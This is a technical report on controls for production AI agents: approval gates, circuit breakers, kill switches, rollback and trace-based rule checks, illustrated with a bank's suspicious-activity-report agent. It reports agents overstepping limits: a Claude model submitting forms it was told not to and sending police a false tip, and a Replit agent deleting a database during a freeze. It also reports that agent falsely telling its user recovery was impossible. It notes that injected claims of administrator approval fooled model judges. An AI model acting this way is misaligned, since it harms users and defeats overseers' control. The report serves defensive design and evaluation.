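# Automatic rollback, kill switches and human review for AI agents that act in production

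## What happens when an agent takes a forbidden action

Automatic rollback, kill switches and human review are ways of responding when an AI agent does something its operator has forbidden. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that its output causes actions in other systems. Companies now let agents send messages, file documents, change records and move money. An action is forbidden if the agent may never take it, or if it requires a person's approval and the agent doesn't have it. When an agent takes a forbidden action, the operator has to decide whether to stop the agent, whether to go back to an earlier version of it, and what to do about any message or payment that has already gone out. A company can automate any one of these decisions and leave the others to people.

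### Agents, tool calls and traces

A chatbot takes in text and returns text, so a wrong answer has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it. An agent uses the same kind of model, but its developer also supplies a list of tools, which are functions in other software, and a program that runs them. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, such as one to send an email with a given address and text. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the run reaches a limit. Because the model only produces text and the program carries out the requests, other software or a person could always step in before an action is taken.

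Some tool calls only read data, while others have side effects, meaning that they change something outside the run, such as a customer's inbox or an account balance. In *Remediation*, an essay on what should follow an agent's mistake, Vanlightly warns that agents which only gather information can also do harm, since people or programs may later act on a wrong finding. That is true, but a wrong finding leaves at least some time for a correction before anyone acts on it, whereas it is too late to recall an email once the wrong person has read it.

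An agent's trace records, in time order, the model's outputs, the tool calls with their arguments and results, and any approvals. Grafana Labs' *Observing agentic AI workflows with Grafana Cloud* (2026) describes the tracing in OpenAI's Agents SDK, which captures model outputs, tool calls, automatic checks ("guardrails"), and handoffs between agents. Traces can branch, as in an example session in OpenAI's documentation where a root agent calls a tool while two subagents run a command and fetch documents. Anyone looking for a forbidden action therefore has to search the subagents' entries as well. If the trace omits an approval, the approved action will look the same as an unapproved one.

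### A bank's agent

OpenAI's *AML Analysis with the Agents SDK on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) demonstrates an agent that analyses one invented money-laundering alert. An import firm deposits $9,200, $9,500 and $9,800 in cash in one day, and that afternoon wires $28,200 of the $28,500 to a supplier abroad. The deposits could be a sign of structuring, which means splitting up cash to stay under a reporting limit, and the wire could be a sign that someone is moving the money on quickly. The agent has three read-only tools and returns an assessment in a fixed format, and ordinary code recomputes the figures in it. Its instructions forbid it to approve its own work or to draft or file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the form on which US banks notify the government of suspected crime.

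Suppose a bank uses a similar agent on real alerts. The agent may read records and write assessments, but it must not file a suspicious activity report without a recorded approval or contact the customer at all. OpenAI's agent could not break either rule with a tool call, because it has no tool for filing reports or sending messages. The bank's agent works inside a case system that gives it access to both functions. A company can easily grant such access by accident when it connects an agent to software it built for its staff.

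Banks file suspicious activity reports (SARs) with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The federal rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks*, covers transactions of at least $5,000 that the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect involve, for example, money from crime or an attempt to evade reporting requirements. The bank has 30 days to file from when it first detects the facts, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. Neither the bank nor anyone working for it may disclose a SAR, or any information that would reveal that one exists, outside a few authorised channels.

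FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) gives three reasons for this secrecy: disclosure can tip off suspects, discourage banks from filing, and endanger the people who file. The trade publication Banking Exchange notes that a customer who learns of a report can also move the money to another bank and carry on there. In 2012 the penalties were up to $100,000 per violation in civil cases, and up to $250,000 and five years in prison in criminal cases. The duty also covers information revealing that no SAR exists, so even reassuring a customer that none was filed could be a breach.

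The bank's own rule is stricter than the law, which allows banks to speak to their customers. An experienced employee might properly ask a customer where some cash came from. But it takes judgement to decide whether a given message would reveal a SAR, while software can check the trace to see whether the agent sent the customer a message at all.

### The timeline of a violation

The sample assessment in OpenAI's demonstration lists the firm's source-of-funds records as unverified and recommends obtaining them. An agent with access to email could treat that recommendation as its next task. The bank's agent, for example, might email the customer to ask for the records and mention that a report is under way.

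1. **The agent proposes the action.** The model outputs a tool call to send the email. Nothing has left the bank yet. An approval gate, which is a pause before an action until a person allows or rejects it, would act here.
2. **The software admits it.** The surrounding program finds that the tool exists and the arguments are well formed, and runs the call. A rule refusing all messages to customers would belong at this step, and in this case the bank has either not written one or left a hole in it.
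3. **The action commits.** The mail server sends the message. This is the commit point, after which the acting system can no longer withdraw the action by itself.
4. **A check detects the violation.** Software reading the trace finds a message to a customer. The natural check is a hard-gate assertion, a pass-or-fail test that developers also use before release, where one failure blocks the release whatever the average score. A soft score, which grades quality against a threshold or a trend, might rate the same run highly, since the assessment itself could be excellent.
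5. **Something stops the agent.** A circuit breaker blocks further actions automatically once a set condition holds, and the moment it does so is the trip. A kill switch is a control, for a person or for software, that stops a running agent and prevents its restart. TechTarget, a technology trade publication, places it outside the model's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot override it.
6. **The bank reverts the agent.** In an agent rollback the bank returns the model, prompt, tools, settings or saved state to an earlier version, perhaps the prompt from before someone added a line about chasing missing records.
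7. **The bank repairs the effects.** Where it cannot exactly undo an action it turns to compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund or a correction notice.
8. **A person reviews the violation.** The case may have been waiting in a review queue, a list of recorded violations for people to examine after the fact.
9. **Service resumes.** A person, or a timer, lets the agent act again.

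The order of steps 5 to 8 is partly a choice. Stopping the agent usually comes first, because an agent that has written to one customer may still have other alerts to process. Repair doesn't have to wait for agent rollback, and after a tip-off it shouldn't, because FinCEN tells institutions to contact FinCEN's lawyers immediately when they learn of an unauthorised disclosure. If the bank's only response is to put the violation in a queue, step 8 comes before the others, and the agent keeps working until somebody gets to the entry.

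Detection can come before the commit point. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that the company runs to catch models trying to break out of a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Detection and stopping both happen between steps 1 and 2, so the blocked attempt leaves nothing to repair.

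It can also come very late. In October 2026 Anthropic reported a set of unintended actions by its models on live websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes the one most like the bank's unapproved filing. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it anyway, several times, because it mistakenly assumed that another confirmation page would follow.

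Another case has a fuller timeline. On July 18, the same model was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, ended the test process responsible, added a further check for future tests, and told the police on October 7. Detection therefore took 72 days, and notifying the police took another nine. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip until then and found it in their records marked as spam. Anthropic was lucky that the website's filter had kept it from investigators.

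Anthropic found these cases by reviewing past transcripts, a search it began only in July, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. A faster search might still have missed the police tip. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, so a check that compared the trace with the instructions would not have flagged the tip. Anthropic has since built measures to detect and block such behaviour, and Search Engine Journal reports that they stopped all the known cases in a test. This is fairly weak evidence that they would stop the next case, because the company already knew about the tested cases when it built the measures.

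### Two meanings of rollback

Engineers use the word "rollback" both for returning an agent to an earlier version and for reversing what the agent did. TechTarget uses it, under one heading, for reverting the state of other systems, undoing the agent's actions and restarting the agent's software. When one word covers all of these steps, a team can easily carry out some and miss the others.

Vanlightly retells a well-known case from Replit, a coding service whose agent deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he ran one anyway and got the data back. The rollback did not change the agent, which could have deleted the database again. At the bank, the likelier mistake is to restore the agent without addressing what it already did. Restoring last week's prompt may well keep the agent from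 writing to the next customer, but the first customer still has the email. This report therefore uses "agent rollback" only for changes to the agent, and "compensation" for actions that offset effects nobody can exactly undo.

The Replit agent's bad advice is also a reason to be wary of letting an agent direct the repair. Vanlightly's other case involves Gemini CLI, a Google command-line agent. It tried to create a folder, did not notice that this had failed, and lost a user's files by moving them one after another to the nonexistent folder. When the user asked it to put them back, it looked for them there. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need controls outside the agent, because the same mistaken view of the world that caused the damage will also spoil the repair.

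### Approval before the action, review after it

Approval gates and review queues are both forms of human oversight, in which a person looks at what an agent wants to do or has done, but only a gate can prevent an action. OpenAI explains in its guide to approvals that the model can still decide an action is needed, such as using a tool to cancel a customer's order, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects it.

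The money-laundering demonstration shows what a recorded approval must contain for software to rely on it. Before a second agent may draft a SAR, the code checks that the latest entry in the case history is a human review, that the reviewer approved drafting, and that the approval refers to the current revision of the analysis. In the demonstration, the reviewer rejects revision 1 because information is missing. Revision 2 states what is missing, and the reviewer has to decide again, while the rejection stays in the history. If approvals were not tied to a revision, an agent could get approval for a cautious assessment and then act on a different one. The final approval covers only drafting, and OpenAI leaves filing out of the demonstration.

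The bank's two rules need different controls. An approval gate suits filing, because the bank has weeks to file and waiting some hours for a reviewer usually does little harm. In urgent cases, such as laundering still in progress, the rule also requires an immediate telephone call to law enforcement. The agent may never contact the customer, so software should block any attempt outright instead of sending it to a reviewer for approval. If a message gets out anyway, the violation can go into a review queue, where a person can judge how serious it is and what to do next, but the customer will already have the email.

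### Where the circuit breaker and the saga come from

Two of these mechanisms are much older than language-model agents. Michael Nygard popularised the software circuit breaker in his book *Release It!*, which *Cascading Failures* (Hunt, 2007) recommended as a new book in May 2007. The circuit breaker addressed a chain reaction in which one service stops answering, and the programs that call it wait, run out of resources and fail too.

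In *Circuit Breaker*, Fowler (2014) illustrates a circuit breaker with a short piece of code that wraps a risky call and counts failures. In the example, five timeouts in a row trip the breaker, and later calls immediately return an error without reaching the service. Fowler adds that staff should be able to trip or reset a breaker by hand.

Fowler's circuit breaker counts failed calls, but an agent's forbidden email is a successful call, because the mail server accepts it and returns no error. A breaker for agents therefore needs an added check that recognises violations, and it can be no more reliable than that check.

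The idea of compensation comes from databases. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, looked at transactions that go on for a long time, possibly hours or days. A database normally treats a transaction as all or nothing and locks the records it touches until it ends, so a long one holds up everybody else. They proposed splitting it into a sequence of smaller transactions T1, T2, ..., Tn, each of which commits on its own, and giving each a compensating transaction C1, C2 and so on. They called the whole a saga. The system then guarantees that one of two things happens. Either the full sequence T1, T2, ..., Tn runs to the end, or the saga breaks off after some step j and the system works backwards:

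T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1

Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a customer booking seats on several flights. If the booking stops after three of five seats, the system cancels those three. They note that this need not return the database to its earlier state, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. Each compensating step therefore subtracts one from the current number of reservations, since restoring the old number would erase the other customers' bookings.

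An agent's run is often structured like a saga, as a series of tool calls that each commit separately. But the programmer of a saga writes a compensating transaction for each step in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it goes. Some of those steps, such as the email to the bank's customer, may have no possible compensating step.

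## Applying pre-release pass-or-fail checks to live traces

The email to the bank's customer cannot be recalled once it is sent, so it matters how early and reliably software recognises a forbidden action. Developers already write hard-gate assertions to test agents before release, and much of that code can also run on the released agent's traces. LangChain's LangSmith supports both pre-release tests and checks on live traces.

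### Writing the filing rule as a test

To turn the bank's filing rule into code, someone has to settle what counts as a recorded approval. As in OpenAI's demonstration, it should cover only the current revision. A precise version of the rule is that whenever the agent files revision r of the report on case c, r must be the latest revision for that case, and the most recent human decision on the case, earlier in the trace, must approve filing r. This is a condition on the order of events, so the code can go through the trace once and keep two values for each case:

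```
current  = {}    # case -> latest revision of the report
approved = {}    # case -> revision a person last approved for filing
                 # (an empty value never equals anything)
for event in trace, oldest first:
    c = event.case
    if event is a new revision:
        current[c] = event.revision
    if event is a human decision:
        if it approves filing:  approved[c] = event.revision
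        else:                   approved[c] = empty
    if event is a call to file a report:
        if not (approved[c] == current[c] == event.revision):
            return FAIL, event
return PASS
```

Here are two invented traces for one case:

| Time | Passing trace | Failing trace |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Agent writes revision 1 | Agent writes revision 1 |
| 09:40 | Reviewer rejects revision 1 | Reviewer approves filing revision 1 |
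| 10:15 | Agent writes revision 2 | Agent writes revision 2 |
| 11:05 | Reviewer approves filing revision 2 | (no decision) |
| 11:06 | Agent files revision 2 | Agent files revision 2 |
| Result | PASS | FAIL at 11:06 |

The code fails the trace because the reviewer approved revision 1 but the agent filed revision 2. A check that only searched for an approval would pass this trace.

Before release, a developer runs this function on complete test traces, and one FAIL blocks the release. On live traffic, the operator can run it after each new event, which detects a bad filing shortly after it happens. To prevent a bad filing, the surrounding program can add the proposed call to the trace so far, run the function, and refuse the call if the result is FAIL.

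The function wrongly passes a second filing of the same approved revision. Agents do sometimes submit a form several times, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did. Clearing the approval after each filing would fix this. The function also accepts "human decision" events in the trace without checking who wrote them, so an agent that could write one could approve its own report. OpenAI therefore advises taking the reviewer's identity from authentication in production systems.

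The validator in OpenAI's money-laundering demonstration applies five pass-or-fail checks to the agent's written assessment. It checks that the assessment concerns the right case, that the agent called all three required tools, that every transaction cited exists, that each finding matches the transactions and the totals computed by ordinary code, and that the fields for drafting authority and the filing decision still read "false" and "not determined". The validator rejects the assessment if any check fails. The notebook also tests the validator with four deliberately bad inputs. In one, the transaction numbers are genuine but the cash total is $50,000 instead of $28,500. Such tests are worth copying because a check that has never rejected anything may be broken.

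The validator checks an assessment and files nothing, so a pass is no evidence of whether an agent with a filing tool would wait for approval. It also cannot catch every claim in free text. For example, a summary stating that the bank must file could pass if the structured fields were correct.

### Rules that can be settled before the run ends

A check that runs before an action has only a prefix of the trace, the events so far. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules can be enforced with only a prefix. The answer depends on safety properties, which are rules where every violation shows up in a finite "bad prefix" that no later event can fix. The filing rule is a safety property because nothing that happens after an unapproved filing makes it approved. Ray proves that a gate that must stop every violation and never alter a compliant run can enforce only safety properties,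 and only those whose good prefixes it can recognise with its memory. The gate checks the trace with the proposed action added, and refuses the action if the result would be a bad prefix. The proof assumes that the gate gets correct answers to any factual question in the rule.

Ray's running example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three policies. The first caps the total the assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. To enforce it, the gate needs a counter for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock to determine the day. With a cap of $10,000 and $9,000 already sent, the gate allows a transfer of $1,000 and refuses one of $2,000. The second policy forbids the assistant from sending anything after the user revokes its access, which the gate can enforce with one stored flag. The third forbids emailing personal information to anyone off an approved list.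 A violation also happens at a definite moment, and the recipient is easy to look up, but deciding whether a text contains personal information takes some judgement about meaning.

"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a different kind of rule. No prefix can break it, because the confirmation could still come. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never arrive, and if it refuses, it interferes with a run that would have complied. Ray notes that a more powerful mechanism could enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation appears. If that is impossible, software can only check the rule once the run is over.

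A deadline makes such a rule easier to check, but not to enforce. Suppose the bank requires someone to decide on every alert within 30 days. Software can detect a breach on day 31, but a gate is of little use because blocking tool calls can't make anyone decide. For duties like this, the bank needs reminders before the deadline.

### Where a rule needs a judge

When a check depends on what a text or action means, developers usually use a model-based judge, which scores the text or action and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more legitimate work. Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions, 35 of which were attack goals. Across the judges, the probability of scoring a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen harmless instruction ranged from 66% to 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

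Ray then set each threshold with a statistical method meant to guarantee a maximum miss rate. At a limit of 5%, every judge blocked everything, largely because the sample was small. Only half of the 35 attacks were available for setting the threshold, too few for the method to certify 5% even for a perfect judge. In the more informative test, with a 10% limit, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1% of attacks and blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

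The text that judges read can also mislead them. Ray added a short passage claiming an administrator's prior approval, and at a fixed threshold the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested. Such a passage would not affect the filing check, which looks for a decision event and ignores what the agent or a customer writes about one.

Ray also tested judges that could block a working agent's calls, running 949 episodes in each condition. The stricter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient judge blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks, which was not a statistically significant improvement. When Ray reran 389 tasks with and without the stricter judge, five attacks succeeded only when it was present. Blocking a call changes what the agent tries next, so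 the effect of a blocking check can't be measured by scoring old traces alone.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes a more extreme case. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, gates blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The finding rests on that single study, and the review gives most of its main claims the lowest grade of certainty.

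A fixed rule avoids the judge's errors, but someone has to write it correctly, and asking a model to write it is risky. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 25% to 34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the intended meaning. For a rule as important as the filing rule, a person should probably write or at least read every line, and test the rule on traces that should fail.

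### A correct gate that covered one service

A well-written rule can still fail because nobody connected it to every tool it should cover. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* (August 2026) gives an example using two open-source tools the company released in June. The first, ASSERT, turns a written requirement into tests. It drafts a list of permitted and forbidden behaviours for people to edit, generates conversations to test those behaviours, runs the conversations against the agent while recording traces, and has a model judge score each trace, according to Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT*. The second, the Agent Control Specification (ACS), applies policies at eight points in an agent's run, including before and after each tool call. A policy can allow, warn, deny or escalate.

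The demonstration agent handles support for a fictional bank. It must have verified authorization before it reads or changes the data of any client in a sensitive risk tier. The bank had a sound, tested gate for deposit accounts, but the loan, brokerage and client-record services it added later never called that gate. Microsoft replaced the gate with one coded rule that checks the risk-tier field in the data from every service, so a new service gets the same protection if it supplies that field.

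On 72 synthetic prompts, the agent broke the requirement in 8% of cases at baseline, 6% with a defensive prompt and 0% with the coded rule. None of the three versions obstructed permitted requests. The difference between 8% and 6% is about two prompts, so the defensive prompt may have had no effect. The drop to zero is more convincing because a known mechanism explains it.

Microsoft's published rule for reading data runs after the tool call. The service returns the record, the rule finds a sensitive tier, and ACS withholds the record from the model. This works because the data has not yet gone anywhere it shouldn't. A check after the call could not stop an email, which has already been sent by the time the tool returns a result.

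Microsoft also tested coercion, where a customer pressures the agent by claiming unverified authority. No field in the data separates these requests from legitimate ones, so the company used a classifier. On 120 new synthetic cases, a hardened prompt and the classifier each reduced forbidden behaviour to 0%. But the hardened prompt wrongly refused or hindered 47% of permitted behaviour, compared with 27% for both the classifier and the baseline agent. The classifier therefore eliminated the violations in this test but left the rate of wrongful obstruction unchanged.

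All of these cases are synthetic. Microsoft presents them to illustrate the method and makes no claim about how often such failures occur in production. The scoring is also imperfect. In Microsoft's validation of ASSERT, model judges typically agreed with human annotators 80% to 90% of the time, and human annotators agreed with one another about 90% of the time.

### How much these checks change what agents do

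Elkoussy and Perez (2026) tested rules about procedure on a larger scale in *AgentLTL*. Their rule language is based on linear temporal logic, a formal way to say that something "always" or "eventually" holds in a sequence of events. The same rules score finished traces and check each proposed call against the prefix, and each rule's severity level determines the response. Rules that can't be decided from a prefix, such as "every search is eventually followed by a citation", are checked when the run ends.

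Each rule has a weight, and the compliance score of a trace is

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

This is a soft score. In Elkoussy and Perez's worked example, the weights add up to 46.5, so a trace that breaks one rule of weight 1 still scores about 0.98. If that rule were the one about filing, the average would hide the violation the bank needs to know about. For a hard gate, the operator should use the verdict on the individual rule.

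The benchmark has 12 procedures that use simple arithmetic tools, and each of seven models ran 360 times in each of three settings. At baseline nothing intervened. Under "block-and-warn", the software blocked a call that broke a rule and returned a warning, but let the same call through if the agent repeated it. Under "soft-block", it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. The average compliance scores were:

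| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models, but soft-block left three below their baseline because it ends the run, so the agent cannot correct itself. Block-and-warn is still the wrong design for an action the agent must never take, because the action goes through if the agent requests it a second time. Elkoussy and Perez found that agents rarely repeated a blocked request, but the bank would be relying on that to prevent the action.

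The baseline runs also show why checking an agent's final answer is not enough. Every model did worst on the overall order of its calls, passing between 11% and 69% of those checks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the order checks. This is worrying because an approval rule is also a rule about order, though an agent that batches arithmetic steps to save effort may still wait for a person's approval when told to.

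*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies agents whose tools change records, using the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's written policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking and get no error. With GPT-4o-mini, an old and inexpensive model, 78% of observed failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong and no tool had reported a problem. The bank's forbidden email is the same kind of failure.

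Reddy and colleagues added four gates, each a short piece of code that reads the database and the proposed call before any change. One blocks cancellations that the fare rules don't allow. When a gate blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. Successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0% of 250, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repeat with new random seeds and 750 runs per condition. Most of the gain came on the 26 tasks where a gate fired. The chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five rose from 8% to 26%.

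The gates varied widely in precision. Reddy and colleagues compared refusals with the correct solutions and found that the cancellation gate was right all 161 times it fired. A gate on baggage allowances was right only 2 of 42 times, a precision of 5%. Both gates are deterministic, so a gate can give consistent results and still be wrong most of the time. An operator should therefore audit each hard-gate assertion separately before letting it stop anything.

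The agent didn't always complete the task after a refusal, either. On one task it kept running into the gate and failed all five runs. The gates didn't improve results on a set of retail tasks, where the tools already refuse forbidden requests. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result hasn't been replicated. Reddy and colleagues evaluated the gates on the same tasks throughout, so the gains could be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

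### Running the same check on live traffic

Evaluation platforms now let developers reuse pre-release checks on live traces. In LangSmith, a team can attach one evaluator both to a set of test examples and to the traces of a deployed agent. Langfuse's *Code evaluators* describes the same arrangement for short Python or TypeScript functions, which can inspect tool calls and apply business rules. Both platforms score operations that the agent has already recorded, so a check on a filing or an email will usually fail only after the commit point. To block the call, the operator has to run the check inside the agent's own program, at a point such as the one ACS provides before each tool call.

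The live version also gets less information. A test example can include a reference answer, but production traces have none, so checks that compare the agent's output with the right answer cannot run. The filing rule is a good candidate for transfer because it doesn't need a reference answer, but it does need history. A Langfuse evaluator receives one recorded operation at a time, has no network access and must finish within two seconds. It can't look up an approval in the bank's case system, so the agent's program has to copy the approval into the record of the filing call. Similarly, each ACS check stands alone, and Microsoft specifies that the surrounding program must include earlier tool calls and approvals in the snapshot it supplies. Even a check that receives a whole run may miss an approval that a reviewer gave the day before in a separate run.

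Records also go missing or arrive late. If the record of an approval is missing, the check fails a proper filing. The more dangerous error occurs when the filing itself is missing from the trace, because the check then finds no violation and passes. Improving the check cannot fix this, so the bank has to compare the traces with an independent list of what went out, such as its mail server's log or its register of submitted reports.

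When records arrive late, the check needs a third result, "unknown", alongside pass and fail. After an action, the software can wait and check again. Before an action, somebody has to decide whether "unknown" should block it. ACS has fail-closed handling for when a policy or its evidence breaks down, whereas the gates that Reddy and colleagues built let a call through if the gate's own code crashed, to avoid blocking legitimate work. For filing, where a short delay rarely matters, refusing is clearly better. OpenAI's demonstration counts a required tool as completed only if the trace contains a matching output. That is sensible for evidence the agent was supposed to gather, but if a call to send a forbidden email has no recorded result, it is safer to assume that the message went out.

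Both platforms let teams save money by scoring only a sample of traffic. Sampling is fine for tracking an average, but a hard-gate assertion is meant to catch single events. If the software checks a random 10% of traces, it has a 10% chance of catching a single violation and a 41% chance of catching at least one of five violations in different traces. A short code assertion costs so little to run that the bank should apply it to every trace and sample only for the model-based judges.

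Checking every trace affects privacy, because LangChain automatically moves a whole trace to extended retention when an online evaluator runs on any part of it. A bank that checked every trace would keep all its customers' data for longer, including traces that reveal that a suspicious activity report exists. With Langfuse, the bank could instead run the check on its own machines and send only the result.

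Tools change after release too. The filing check above looks for "a call to file a report", which real code would probably identify by the tool's name. If a developer later adds a second tool that can submit reports, the check will pass every filing made through the new tool. Microsoft's deposit gate failed in a similar way. A more robust design labels each tool by its effect, such as "contacts customer" or "files report", and blocks any tool without a label.

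LangChain recommends adding failing live traces to the test set. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* automates part of this by generating a test suite from five traced runs and the feedback on them. A live trace that broke the filing rule would make a good test case, because the next version of the check must fail it.

### What zero failures in 72 tests can show

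Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability p on each test, and the tests are independent and representative of real use. The chance of 72 tests without a failure is (1 − p)^72. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/72) ≈ 0.041.

With no failures in 72 tests, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 400 violations in 10,000 similar requests. The 120 clean cases in Microsoft's coercion test would lower that limit to about 2.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 tests without a failure.

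This calculation assumes that the cases are independent and representative, and synthetic cases are neither. A model generates them from one description of the behaviour, so many will be variations on the same idea. An agent that handles one variation correctly will probably handle the others, so 72 cases may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones. The cases also aren't drawn from real customers' requests, and Microsoft itself warns that synthetic interactions can miss failures that appear only in production. The choice of cases can greatly change a result. Reddy and colleagues measured a gain of 12.4 percentage points on all 50 airline tasks, but 30 points on eight tasks chosen because the relevant failures were common in them. The true rate at a real bank could therefore be above 4% or far below it.

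More tests of the same kind add very little for a coded rule. Once the rule has correctly blocked one unauthorized request to the loan service, it will block the next one with the same fields. The remaining danger is a service that the rule doesn't cover, where the agent could break the requirement every time while the score on the 72 prompts stayed at zero. To find that service, the bank needs a complete list of the agent's tools and, for each tool, at least one test request that should be blocked.

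## Deciding when a circuit breaker trips and how much it stops

A check such as the filing rule gives a result for one trace, and a gate can use that result to refuse one tool call, after which the agent carries on. A circuit breaker also keeps state between calls, so a violation at 11:06 can block a call at 11:07 that would have passed every check on its own. The operator has to decide what trips the breaker and how much it then blocks.

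### Closed, open and half-open

The names of the breaker's states come from electrical circuits, where current flows only if the circuit is closed. A closed breaker lets tool calls through and an open one refuses them. A half-open breaker allows a few trial runs, to find out whether it is safe to close again. A breaker for the bank's agent could work like this:

```
state    = CLOSED
refusals = []                  # times of refused violations

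before each tool call:
    if state is OPEN:                              refuse and return
    if state is HALF_OPEN and run is not a trial:  refuse and return
    result = check(trace + proposed call)
    if result is PASS:  let the call through
    else:               refuse the call
    if result is FAIL:
        add the current time to refusals
        if state is HALF_OPEN or 3 refusals in the last hour:
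            state = OPEN

after each tool call:
    if check(trace) is FAIL:  state = OPEN         # one is enough

when a person signs off a fix:                     OPEN -> HALF_OPEN
when 20 trial runs pass:                           HALF_OPEN -> CLOSED
```

The numbers are arbitrary. If the software blocks an email to a customer, nobody outside the bank has seen it, so the breaker only counts the attempt. If the email goes out anyway, perhaps because the tool's real effect became clear only from its result, the breaker opens at once. A cautious bank might open it on the first blocked attempt, since the same agent could well try again on the next alert.

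Fowler's circuit breaker for failing services trips only after several timeouts, because single timeouts are common and mostly harmless. If an agent must never email customers, its breaker should trip after one confirmed email, since that email has already broken the rule.

Fowler's breaker also becomes half-open after a set time and closes if a trial call succeeds. That makes sense for a service, because it often recovers without the caller's help and a failed trial only causes one more timeout. But a fault in an agent's prompt or tools remains until someone fixes it. If the same version gets a similar alert tomorrow, it will probably write to the customer again, so a live trial could cause a second disclosure. The code above therefore has no timer, and its trial runs should use a copy of the email tool that sends nothing.

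A timer is fine for breakers that only limit speed or spending. The sample code in *Algorithmic Circuit Breakers* (Ugbomeh, 2026) halts a run after 120 seconds, 25 tool calls or 50,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes). The next run starts with these counts at zero, and nobody has to approve it.

### Before, at or after the commit point

The same rule can run in the agent's own program, in the system that carries out the action, or on the recorded trace.

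| Where the check runs | What it can prevent | Delay | What is left to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the commit point, in the agent's program | Violations through the tools it covers | Added to every call | Earlier steps of the same task |
| At the commit point, in the mail or filing system | Violations through any tool that uses that system | Added to every message or filing | Earlier steps, and drafts or internal records |
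| After the commit point, on the trace | Only later actions | None for the agent, but the trip comes late | The action itself, and any others before the trip |

The delay from checking coded rules hardly matters, whereas human approval can take hours. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) measured a median of 0.205 milliseconds to check an agent's whole plan with rules and a small statistical model.

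A developer can't bypass a check at the commit point by adding a second email tool, as long as both tools use the same mail server. *Environment Steering* (2026) takes a similar approach by putting its checks in the agent's environment. Before an action commits, the software checks where the action's data came from, and if it refuses the action, it sends the agent corrective feedback. Across four benchmarks, this reduced the success rate of attacks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%, and agents completed up to 12.7% more tasks than with no defence.

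Checks on tool calls don't catch harm in the agent's written answer. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests guardrails verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. With the guardrails in place, attacks that worked through the text of a reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0% without them.

Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping an agent in the middle of a multi-step transaction can leave systems inconsistent. If an agent has debited one account and the breaker opens before it credits the other, the money is missing until someone completes or reverses the transfer. The breaker should either let both steps finish or refuse both at the start.

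### How many trips are real

Suppose the bank's agents perform 10,000 runs a day and one run in 10,000 contains a violation. The check detects 99% of violations and wrongly fails 0.1% of clean runs. On an average day this gives

true trips = 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.99 ≈ 1

false trips = 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

share of trips that are true = 0.99 / (0.99 + 10.0) ≈ 9%.

About ten of every eleven trips are false alarms, even though the check is right 99.9% of the time. Catching more violations would barely change this, since only 9% of trips would be real even if the check caught every one. Reducing false positives helps far more. If the check wrongly failed 0.01% of clean runs, half the trips would be real. For nine in ten to be real, it could wrongly fail only about one clean run in 91,000.

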